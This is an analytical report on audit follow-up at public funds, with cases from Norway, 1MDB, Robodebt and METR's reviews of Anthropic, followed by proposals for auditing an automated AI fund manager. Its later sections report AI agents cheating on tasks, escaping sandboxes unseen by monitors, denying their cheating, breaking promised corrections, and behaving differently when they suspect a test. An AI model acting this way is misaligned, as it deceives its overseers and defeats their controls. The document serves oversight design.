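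The auditors made a similar complaint about American mortgage bonds. The bank started buying these through outside managers in 2002 because its own staff lacked the expertise. It did not have enough expertise until 2007, although the ministry's guidelines required it to be able to measure the risks of a new kind of investment before starting. The ministry took note of the breach and pointed out that the bank's board was responsible for compliance.

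The fund's one firm risk limit capped the expected standard deviation of the difference between its return and the benchmark's at 1.5 percentage points. The fund breached this limit in October 2008, but the ministry explained that the strategies that lost the most had used relatively little of the limit, which captured rare events poorly. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund exactly at the limit should fall 3.4 points or more behind its benchmark only about one year in 85. An automated manager could likewise comply with a limit while taking a risk that the limit doesn't measure.

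The ministry acted on the findings. In a report to parliament in spring 2009, it said it would consider limits on leverage. It commented on the auditors' work in May and put new rules out for consultation on 31 August. The mandate that took effect in 2011 required the bank to set limits on leverage and securities lending, and cut the permitted deviation from the benchmark to one percentage point.

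The scrutiny committee did not question the finance minister about the leverage until 9 February 2010, and by the time it had an answer eight days later, the draft rules were five months old. The auditors probably did more than the committee to prompt the change, and the losses may have done more than either. In March 2009, before the ministry had commented on the audit, a member of parliament proposed a special audit of the fund, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om undersøkelse av forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond* (2009).

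On a smaller issue, which took longer, the auditors asked whether Norges Bank should also press the companies it invests in to pay their taxes. The ministry said this would confuse the bank's role as an investor with the state's role as a tax collector, and the auditors dropped the question. In February 2021 NBIM, the part of the bank that runs the fund, wrote to the ministry about tax and transparency, according to NBIM's list of its letters. It was responding to a request from parliament, which had considered the annual report on the fund.

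The ministry can also end up defending the bank. In a later audit, the auditors called it reprehensible that Norges Bank had paid an outside manager NOK 500 million in fees on a mandate of NOK 3.3 billion, or about 15%. Top1000funds' *Norway's auditor slams manager fees as 'reprehensible'* reports that a junior finance minister appeared to defend the payment, saying that good managers cost money and had earned the fund far more. Norway may have done well out of the arrangement, but a ministry that judges fees by results will rarely object to them when returns are high.

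The Supervisory Council's position is different because it sits inside the bank, but parliament appoints its members. Its influence depends a lot on what it asks for. It once recommended that the bank's board clarify who the bank was trying to reach with its communications. According to a 2022 committee report from the Stortinget, the council later received a presentation of a reputation survey, which does not clearly address that recommendation.

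The council had far more effect in 2020, when Norges Bank hired Nicolai Tangen, a hedge fund founder, to run the fund. The council criticised how the bank had handled his conflicts of interest and took the matter to parliament, whose finance committee demanded stricter terms that August. Within days Tangen agreed to give up his stake in his firm, and he started work in September. Parliament got this result without overriding the bank's independence in investing. The case involved one named person, a start date only days away, and a remedy that everyone could see.

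### Malaysia's 1MDB

Malaysia's state fund 1MDB had the opposite problem to Norway's, since the prime minister had too much power over it. Najib Razak was both prime minister and finance minister, so he headed the ministry that owned the fund. He also chaired its advisory board, and Article 117 of 1MDB's constitution required his written approval for its deals.

The parliamentary accounts committee reported on the fund on 7 April 2016, when the fund's debt had reached about RM50 billion. It found that senior managers had withheld crucial information from the board and carried out transactions without its approval. It also blamed the board, but did not implicate Najib (Reuters, *Malaysia Parliament Group Slams State Fund Board for 1MDB Scandal*, 2016).

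The people involved could all blame somebody else. The managers had borrowed RM5 billion without the board's permission. Asked about this, the former chief executive, Shahrol Halmi, told the committee that Article 117 overrode the board's authority, according to *PM's Signature (And Only His Signature) Was On Every Decision Of 1MDB* (2016) by Sarawak Report, a website critical of the government. The board could say that the managers had withheld information from it. Najib was officially an adviser.

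Malay Mail (2016) reported that the committee recommended abolishing the advisory board and Article 117, and replacing every reference to the prime minister in the company's constitution with the finance minister. The committee also wanted Shahrol investigated. Najib promised to "study and act on" the recommendations, and the fund's board offered to resign, according to SBS's *Malaysia's 1MDB board offers to resign* (2016).

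The changes to the company's structure came quickly. The Japan Times (2016) reported that on 4 May, 27 days after the report, the finance ministry agreed to dissolve the company's advisory board and amend its constitution, as the committee had asked. The ministry also agreed to take over the fund's property companies and land, according to The Edge Markets. Measured by the share of recommendations implemented, this response would look excellent.

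Replacing the prime minister with the finance minister as the decision-maker changed nothing while Najib held both posts. The recommendation followed the practice at the ministry's other companies and would have made sense in most years. The committee could have asked for a decision-maker who did not also own the fund or advise it, but the government's own MPs might not have voted for such a report.

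The question of who was personally responsible went unresolved until after Najib's coalition lost the May 2018 election, the first defeat of a Malaysian government since independence. Within weeks the new government released the auditor general's report on 1MDB, which its predecessor had kept secret, and that July prosecutors brought the first charges against Najib. Shahrol later testified for the prosecution. Courts convicted Najib in 2020 over a former subsidiary of the fund and in 2025 over 1MDB itself.

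The auditor general also alleged in late 2018 that passages had disappeared from the audit report before the committee saw it. Prosecutors charged Najib and a later chief executive of the fund over this, and a court acquitted both in 2023. A committee that relies on the auditor's report cannot easily tell if something is missing from it.

The committee's report probably helped the later cases by putting evidence on the record. It could not have caused them alone, because it had already been public for two years when the government fell. While the person at the top of the chain controlled the rest of it, the committee got only the remedies that did him no harm.

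### Australia's Robodebt scheme

People made the contested decisions in Norway and Malaysia. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, a computer system demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The system applied a simple rule and was nothing like modern AI, but officials still had to answer for decisions that none of them had made individually.

The rule, called income averaging, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would treat the person as having hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The scheme recovered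 more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily.

According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the social services department received legal advice against averaging in November 2014, before the scheme began. After a public outcry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017. Like an audit office, the Ombudsman can recommend changes but not compel them. The report called for changes such as clearer letters and more help for people who had to find old records, and the departments accepted the recommendations.

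The scheme would have continued even if the departments had carried out every recommendation perfectly, because the Ombudsman had not told them to stop averaging or said that it was unlawful. A tracker could have shown them all as implemented while the system went on raising unlawful debts.

The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme looked at why the Ombudsman had missed this. The New Daily (2023) reported that Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, was shown emails and other documents that flagged the scheme's possible illegality. She had never seen them before because the human services department had not handed them over, and she concluded that the department had not taken part in good faith.

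A separate body, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that a deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

The Ombudsman's office was a victim, but it also made mistakes. The Royal Commission found that the acting Ombudsman should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness and that his office should have sought outside legal advice, according to The Canberra Times. In the commission's view, the report's silence on the question gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". This may be the worst result an auditor can produce, because a department that has accepted every recommendation can cite the review instead of defending itself.

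Neilson (2023) explains in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in September 2017 the social services department's lawyers sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful.

Court challenges ended the scheme. Early in 2019 a woman challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service, and the department cancelled the debt, which left the court little to decide. A second woman then sued. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaging alone could not lawfully support a debt. In November the government stopped raising debts that way and conceded the second case.

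The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. Averaging continued for almost three more years. The department could satisfy the Ombudsman by rewriting its letters, but a judge would have asked whether the debt was valid.

As in Malaysia, the full investigation came only after a change of government. Labor won the May 2022 election, and the Royal Commission started work that August.

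### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026, a reviewer with no power to punish also examined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. The reviewer was METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI systems and does not accept payment for it. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to recognise when AI is greatly speeding up its own research. The threshold is a doubling of the normal pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it.

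METR had influenced, or at least tried to influence, Anthropic's reporting before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. METR later updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that research has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
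| 26 October | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public, and says it has not designated any current model as past the threshold |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the filing to say that it may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes two assessments |
| 10 November | Anthropic amends the filing again to say that it has met the threshold |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public report had understated the speed-up. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public report's "less than a factor of 2" was true, but it would also have been true of 1.1.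 Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

Five days after METR published, the company announced that it had met the threshold. The dates do not support counting this as a success for outside review.

Anthropic changed its position most clearly on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the new wording. METR published three days later, so publication cannot have caused that change, but METR could still have influenced it privately. METR had worked with the company's data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's work, so it presumably saw the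 assessments before the public did.

The two organisations were also answering different questions. METR asked whether models that already existed in July might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said on 9 November that it thought its newest model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both may have been watching the same trend, which would have reached the threshold with or without a reviewer.

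The share sale gave the company another reason to speak up. In the United States, investors can sue over a materially misleading registration statement, so lawyers would have wanted it to describe the threshold cautiously whatever METR said. Separating these explanations would require dated drafts and minutes showing who proposed each change and why.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions. These terms were better than those of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely,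 although it removed nothing.

The announcement also led to no outside penalty. Anthropic sets the threshold, decides when it has been met and chooses most of what follows. Its plans include recording critical development work and testing its models more thoroughly, and on 10 November it was still evaluating the implications. An audited department that wrote its own recommendations, even in good faith, would be in a similar position.

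### When a person can say the system decided

The people responsible for a fund have four main motives to respond to a finding: their careers, their reputations, the next election and legal liability. An automated manager weakens some of these motives by giving them an excuse. In the earlier decision model, the excuse reduces what they lose if they are noticed, but not their chance of being noticed.

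**Elections** still work when the harm is large and voters know whom to blame. Malaysians did not need to understand Article 117 to vote against Najib. But Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 with Robodebt still running, after more than two years of complaints from the scheme's victims. They were a small share of voters, and many had a letter saying the debt was their own fault. It would be even harder for voters to punish a government for a fund that slowly takes too much risk, because nobody loses anything until the market falls.

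Career consequences are a less reliable way to get people to act. The official who headed the human services department when the Ombudsman reported went on to run two other departments. The Goulburn Post reports that the Royal Commission recommended clearly giving the public service commissioner the power to inquire into the conduct of former agency heads. This suggests that a new post can easily protect someone from being held to account. Tangen faced the consequences before he started the job, when a committee has the most leverage over a person's career.

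Reputational pressure depends on a person's name being attached to the decision. A chief executive who overruled the risk team to buy a bank's shares will be embarrassed if the bank fails. If a system bought the shares, the chief executive can say that it had performed well in tests and that no one could have foreseen the failure, and some listeners will sympathise.

Legal liability remains much stronger for the institution than for individual officials. The second woman's case would have been just as strong if a clerk had averaged her income by hand, because the court was deciding whether the debt was lawful, not who had calculated it. The anti-corruption commission considered referring two officials for prosecution but referred neither. Their key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings, so an inquiry can get the truth out of witnesses but lose the chance to punish them.

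The finding against the deputy secretary was about misleading the Ombudsman, which the computer did not do, so blaming the system would have been no defence. Even when a fund is fully automated, people still decide what limits to give the manager, what to tell the auditors, and whether to leave it running after they have been warned.

Committees and auditors should therefore focus on making those decisions visible. Suppose the auditors of the £40 billion fund find that its automated manager has again exceeded the 5% limit on investment in one company. They could write to each board member by name, describing the breach and asking the board to vote within 20 working days on whether to change the manager's limits, suspend it or let it continue. The board would also be asked to record the vote. South Africa's process starts with a similar notice. Board members who vote to continue will have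 accepted the risk themselves, so they can't later blame it on the system.

The minister also needs a notice, but about the mandate. The Royal Commission thought that one of the ministers responsible for Robodebt should at least have told his department to produce any legal advice it had. A minister who has received the auditors' letter, and must tell the committee by a fixed date whether the mandate will change, cannot use never having asked as an excuse. The minister can reply even if the law prevents ministers from interfering with the fund's investments.

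The Robodebt Royal Commission proposed that departments document the basis for the assumptions behind measures like Robodebt, and that budget proposals record whether the government's own solicitor had reviewed and agreed with the legal advice. A fund could do something similar for its automated manager by having a named executive sign, once a year, a list of the assumptions the manager depends on, such as how quickly it could sell its largest holdings. This might produce a lot of careful but useless paperwork, so the list should be short enough for a committee member to ask about every line.

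## Getting an automated fund manager to change

After a board votes to change how its automated manager invests, someone still has to make the change and ensure that it lasts. A human fund manager may start behaving differently soon after reading a critical audit report, but changing an AI system's behavior usually requires a person to alter the system or the software around it.

### How much public funds let AI decide

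Norway's oil fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, says it will eventually let AI systems make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026). About half of its 700 employees write their own AI tools with Anthropic's Claude and use them mostly to gather information for decisions that people make, for example by monitoring the 7,000 companies the fund invests in.

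The fund's own documents fit this account. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) describes new tools that help its staff analyse risk and assess investments. Its plan for the years to 2028, *Strategy 28*, includes a simulator that gives human portfolio managers feedback on their strengths and weaknesses.

*Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (The Star, 2026) reports that the fund's head of AI expects some agents eventually to make limited decisions on their own. DK Havenergi quotes a fund official as saying that staff will at some point trust an agent with some decisions, "and we will simply monitor what it does". The fund invests in ten companies for every employee, so it has an obvious reason to delegate. When parliament's finance committee held a hearing on the fund in May, the chief executive still answered for its investments in person. His opening statement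 is Tangen (2026), *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*.

In Norway, an automated manager that trades without anyone's approval is still only a plan, though other public funds may have gone further without announcing it. Evidence on how such a manager would respond to an audit finding therefore has to come from AI systems doing other jobs.

### Six ways to change the system

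| Change | Who has to act | How long it lasts | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit in software | The board sets it and engineers build it | Until someone alters the code | An upgrade drops it, or a new kind of investment falls outside it |
| New instruction | Whoever writes the manager's standing instructions | Until the next rewrite | Another instruction conflicts with it, or the manager does not follow it |
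| Note in working memory | Staff, or the manager itself | Perhaps only days | The manager overwrites it or never looks it up |
| Retraining | The model's developer or the fund's own specialists | As long as the fund uses that version | The fund moves to a newer version |
| Fewer permissions | Executives | Until someone restores them | Temporary access becomes permanent, or approvers stop reading |
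| Replacement | The board | Until the next replacement | The new system has the same fault |

The auditor does not appear in the second column. If a fund replies that "the manager has been told", this could refer to a new instruction or to a note that will be gone in a week, so auditors should ask which change the fund made and who can undo it.

A hard limit is a check outside the AI model that rejects any order taking the fund over 5% in one company. It works whatever the manager is trying to do, provided that the manager cannot alter the check or trade some other way. That condition is becoming harder to meet. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a system can reach, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

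The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how well AI models can escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checks their actions but not their written reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for the most weakly protected sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Fewer than 15% of attempts by models tested earlier succeeded in this way. The researchers told the models to escape and used a version of Mythos without its safeguards, so the test measured ability, not inclination. Still, a fund should keep its limit on a system that the automated manager has no permission to change.

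An AI agent works from standing instructions that describe its job, and it takes minutes to add a sentence about the 5% limit. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to them in their reasoning. A fund's instructions may also conflict if they require both a high return and caution.

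A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months writes notes and looks them up later. But a note about an audit finding could do harm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled "rejected" copied it anyway. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. These agents were trying to pass automated checks, not manage money, but it seems wise for a note to state the limit without describing how the manager got round it.

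Retraining means adjusting the model by giving it many examples or rewarding the behaviour the fund wants. It does not depend on the manager finding a note. However, it can change other behaviour too, and a fund that rents its model may have to ask the supplier to do it. The fund would also have to check the result again whenever it adopted a newer model, which could be several times a year at the current pace.

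Taking away permissions limits the damage without changing the manager's behaviour. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that an agent with more access can do more harm if it exceeds its instructions, and names financial services as one high-stakes setting. A fund could stop its manager from trading derivatives, or require a person to approve any order above £100 million, though approval only helps if that person sometimes refuses.

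Replacing the manager is the most drastic choice, but it can undo the earlier repairs. The new manager will not have the old one's notes or retraining, and somebody has to remember to copy the instruction and reconnect the hard limit.

### Why a penalty falls on people

Unlike an official, an automated manager has no salary, savings or career to lose, and it has no evident reason to trade differently to avoid a bad headline. If a court fined the fund, the fine would come out of the public's money.

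In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, three AI models (GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro) played chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer, and they cheated less when they had a workable alternative. So an automated fund manager might break its limit less often if the fund deducted points from its performance score for every breach.

But then the manager may break the limit whenever it forecasts an extra profit larger than the deduction. Suppose a breach takes £2 million off its score, and it forecasts that an oversized holding will earn an extra £5 million. Breaking the limit would then add £3 million to its score. The fund could raise the deduction, but it would have to guess the largest profit the manager could ever forecast from a breach, which a hard limit makes unnecessary.

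A sanction that follows an audit also arrives months after the trades, and it affects the system only if a person responds by making one of the six changes. The sanction therefore puts pressure on the board members, executives and ministers responsible for the system, who have careers and reputations to lose.

An automated fund manager that responded to the threat of replacement would have a reason to hide its breaches, and so would be harder to audit.

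### Whether an obedient system needs a sanction

Arguably, none of this matters much for an automated fund manager that follows instructions. It does not face the burdens that lead officials to ignore recommendations, so the right instruction should be enough.

AI developers' published rules support this up to a point. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts them under human oversight and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A fund manager that behaved this way would miss its return target rather than break its 5% limit.

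However, these rules describe only what the companies want. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI systems will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A larger difficulty is that the automated manager takes its instructions from the fund's executives. It would be alarming if an outsider, even an auditor, could change a £40 billion fund's trading by sending it a message. But if the executives decide to ignore the auditor, an obedient manager will carry out that decision. Australia's Robodebt system, for example, did exactly what officials had designed it to do. An obedient manager removes one possible source of resistance to audit recommendations, but the executives remain, and in ordinary government people in their position cause most of the resistance.

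### The shopkeeper that went back to discounts

The best-known evidence against relying on obedience comes from a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the store. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Customers persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away.

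One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Claudius had accepted the recommendation and not implemented it, a pattern an auditor would recognise. This is weaker evidence of disobedience than it looks, because the employee was a customer and Anthropic describes only a conversation, not a change to Claudius's instructions or to the checkout software. Of the six changes, Claudius had at most a note. Anthropic also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the same trait probably led Claudius to make the promise to the employee and then to break it when the next customer asked for a code.

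Anthropic proposed stronger instructions and better tools, and in the longer term retraining that would reward sound business decisions. It tried the first two, along with newer models, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports the results. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. Staff also made it follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which Anthropic counted among its most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

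Another change worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

The shop could have cut discounts by 80% and still lost more money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it had been giving 100 discounts of $2.50 and 20 refunds of $10 a month, which cost it $450. If it then gave 20 discounts and 60 refunds, they would cost $650. An auditor who had recommended fewer discounts could close the recommendation even though the shop was losing more. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and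 shared many of its blind spots. A fund that has one AI system approve another's trades could also find that the two share blind spots.

Correction did sometimes work at once. An engineer asked the two agents for a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Nobody would deliver onions to the shop. The engineer would buy them elsewhere, and whichever side the market price favoured would pay the other the difference. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan. This supports the obedience view, but the correction depended on someone who happened to know the law and was reading the messages.

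Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. An automated fund manager would deal with people who have far more to gain by persuading it, such as a broker with a large block of unwanted shares to sell.

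Newer models are better at business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, against $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Real shops are still harder. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) describes one that had no customers and was losing money fast. Neither result measures whether a correction lasts. Testing that would require correcting an agent, leaving it alone for a few months and then checking whether it still followed the correction.

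### How often AI agents cheat

An agent may break a rule to reach a target, which is a different problem from forgetting a correction. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures this kind of rule-breaking. Its reward hacking test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. Faisal reports that in one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using.

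OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The spread makes replacement look like a more serious option, since choosing a different model could matter more than rewording an instruction. But even the best score is not very reassuring for a fund. If a manager had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 250 trading days, it would have about an 87% chance of cheating at least once in a year. At 4.1% a day, the fund could expect about ten incidents a year. Gray Swan's scenarios presumably offer more tempting shortcuts than a normal day's trading, so the real figures should be lower,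 but the fund would have to test the manager on its own work to find out by how much.

Asking the manager is a poor substitute for testing it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks all cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute counted a run as cheating when a model went outside the scope of the task or took an explicitly prohibited action. Another AI model did the counting and may have missed cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

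A sanction would probably have no effect on an automated fund manager, and the fund can't rely on the manager's good intentions either. Somebody else has to enforce limits on it, and the people responsible need a reason to keep those limits in place.

### Testing whether the change worked

Suppose that the £40 billion fund has given its manager a new instruction on the 5% limit and built a block into the trading software. The auditors could test both in four steps:

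1. The fund records exactly which model it is using, with its instructions, notes and permissions, and changes nothing during the test.
2. The auditors replay past decisions. They give the manager the holdings and market data from every day on which it broke the limit, plus other days chosen at random, and examine the orders it produces. They repeat each day several times, because an AI model can respond differently to the same information.
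3. They try cases that the fund has never seen. Two companies might merge when the fund has 3% in each, or a broker might send a persuasive message about a bargain.
4. They run everything in a simulated market, once with the block on and once with it off.

The auditors test with the block on to learn whether the fund as a whole keeps to the limit, and with it off to learn whether the manager would have broken the limit. If a fund passes only with the block on, its board ought to know that the fund depends entirely on one piece of software.

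The replay mostly shows that the fund has fixed the faults it already knew about. Its engineers have had plenty of time to adjust the system to those days, and the model's training data may include news of what happened next. The unseen cases therefore matter more, and the auditors should keep them secret, as Gray Swan does with its test items to keep them out of training data.

If the manager passes every trial, there is a simple way to work out how much that proves. Call the true breach rate *p*. If the trials are independent, then:

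> Chance of no breach in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The auditors want the highest breach rate *p* that could still plausibly have produced a clean result. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean trials, that is 1%. As a check, a manager that breached in exactly 1% of cases would get through 300 trials without a breach 4.9% of the time.

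Here is what different numbers of clean trials would support, if each trial stands for one trading day and a year has 250 of them:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on breach rate | Breaches a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25 |
| 100 | 3% | 7.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 750 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25 |

A breach rate below 1% could still mean two or three breaches a year. A single breach in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

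Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the auditors wrote 10 cases and ran each 30 times, and the manager always did the same thing in the same case, they would have only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 26%. The cases also have to resemble those the fund will face, though they can be somewhat harder, since a clean result is then more impressive.

### When the manager suspects a test

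The calculation assumes that the manager behaves the same way in a trial as it does with real money. The AI Security Institute gave reason to doubt this in December 2026. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suspecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, 凤凰网 reports.

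Suppose a manager recognises 96% of the auditors' trials as tests and never breaks the limit in those. In the other 4%, and whenever it is trading for real, it breaks the limit 5% of the time. Its breach rate in the trials is 4% × 5%, or 0.2%, so it has about a 55% chance of getting through all 300 without a breach. If it does, the auditors would report a breach rate below 1%, when the true rate in real trading is 5%. More trials would help a little, but if the manager recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

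The auditors could still usefully read the manager's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over very long texts.

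It helps to make the trials look like ordinary work. The fund could run a copy of the manager on live market data for several months and send its orders to a simulated market. The copy would see the same prices and news as the real manager, so it would have fewer clues that it was being tested, but it might notice that its own trades never moved a price.

An automated fund manager may behave differently if it suspects a test. Records of real trading are the only evidence that this cannot easily distort, but they accumulate slowly. If the fund stays under its limit for the 60 consecutive trading days that the auditors recommend checking, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the daily chance of a breach, at 95% confidence. A year without a breach gives 1.2%. The real bounds are higher, because the fund's holdings change little from one day to the next, so the days are far from independent.

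The software block is less exposed to the problem, because it rejects an oversized order whether or not the manager detects a test. Auditors can test the block directly by submitting their own orders, and should probably give the result more weight than 300 clean trials of the manager.

Both results apply only to the version the auditors tested. If the fund changes the instructions, or the supplier updates the model, the count of clean trials goes back to zero. The fund's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and a named executive should have to repeat the test before the new version places its first order.
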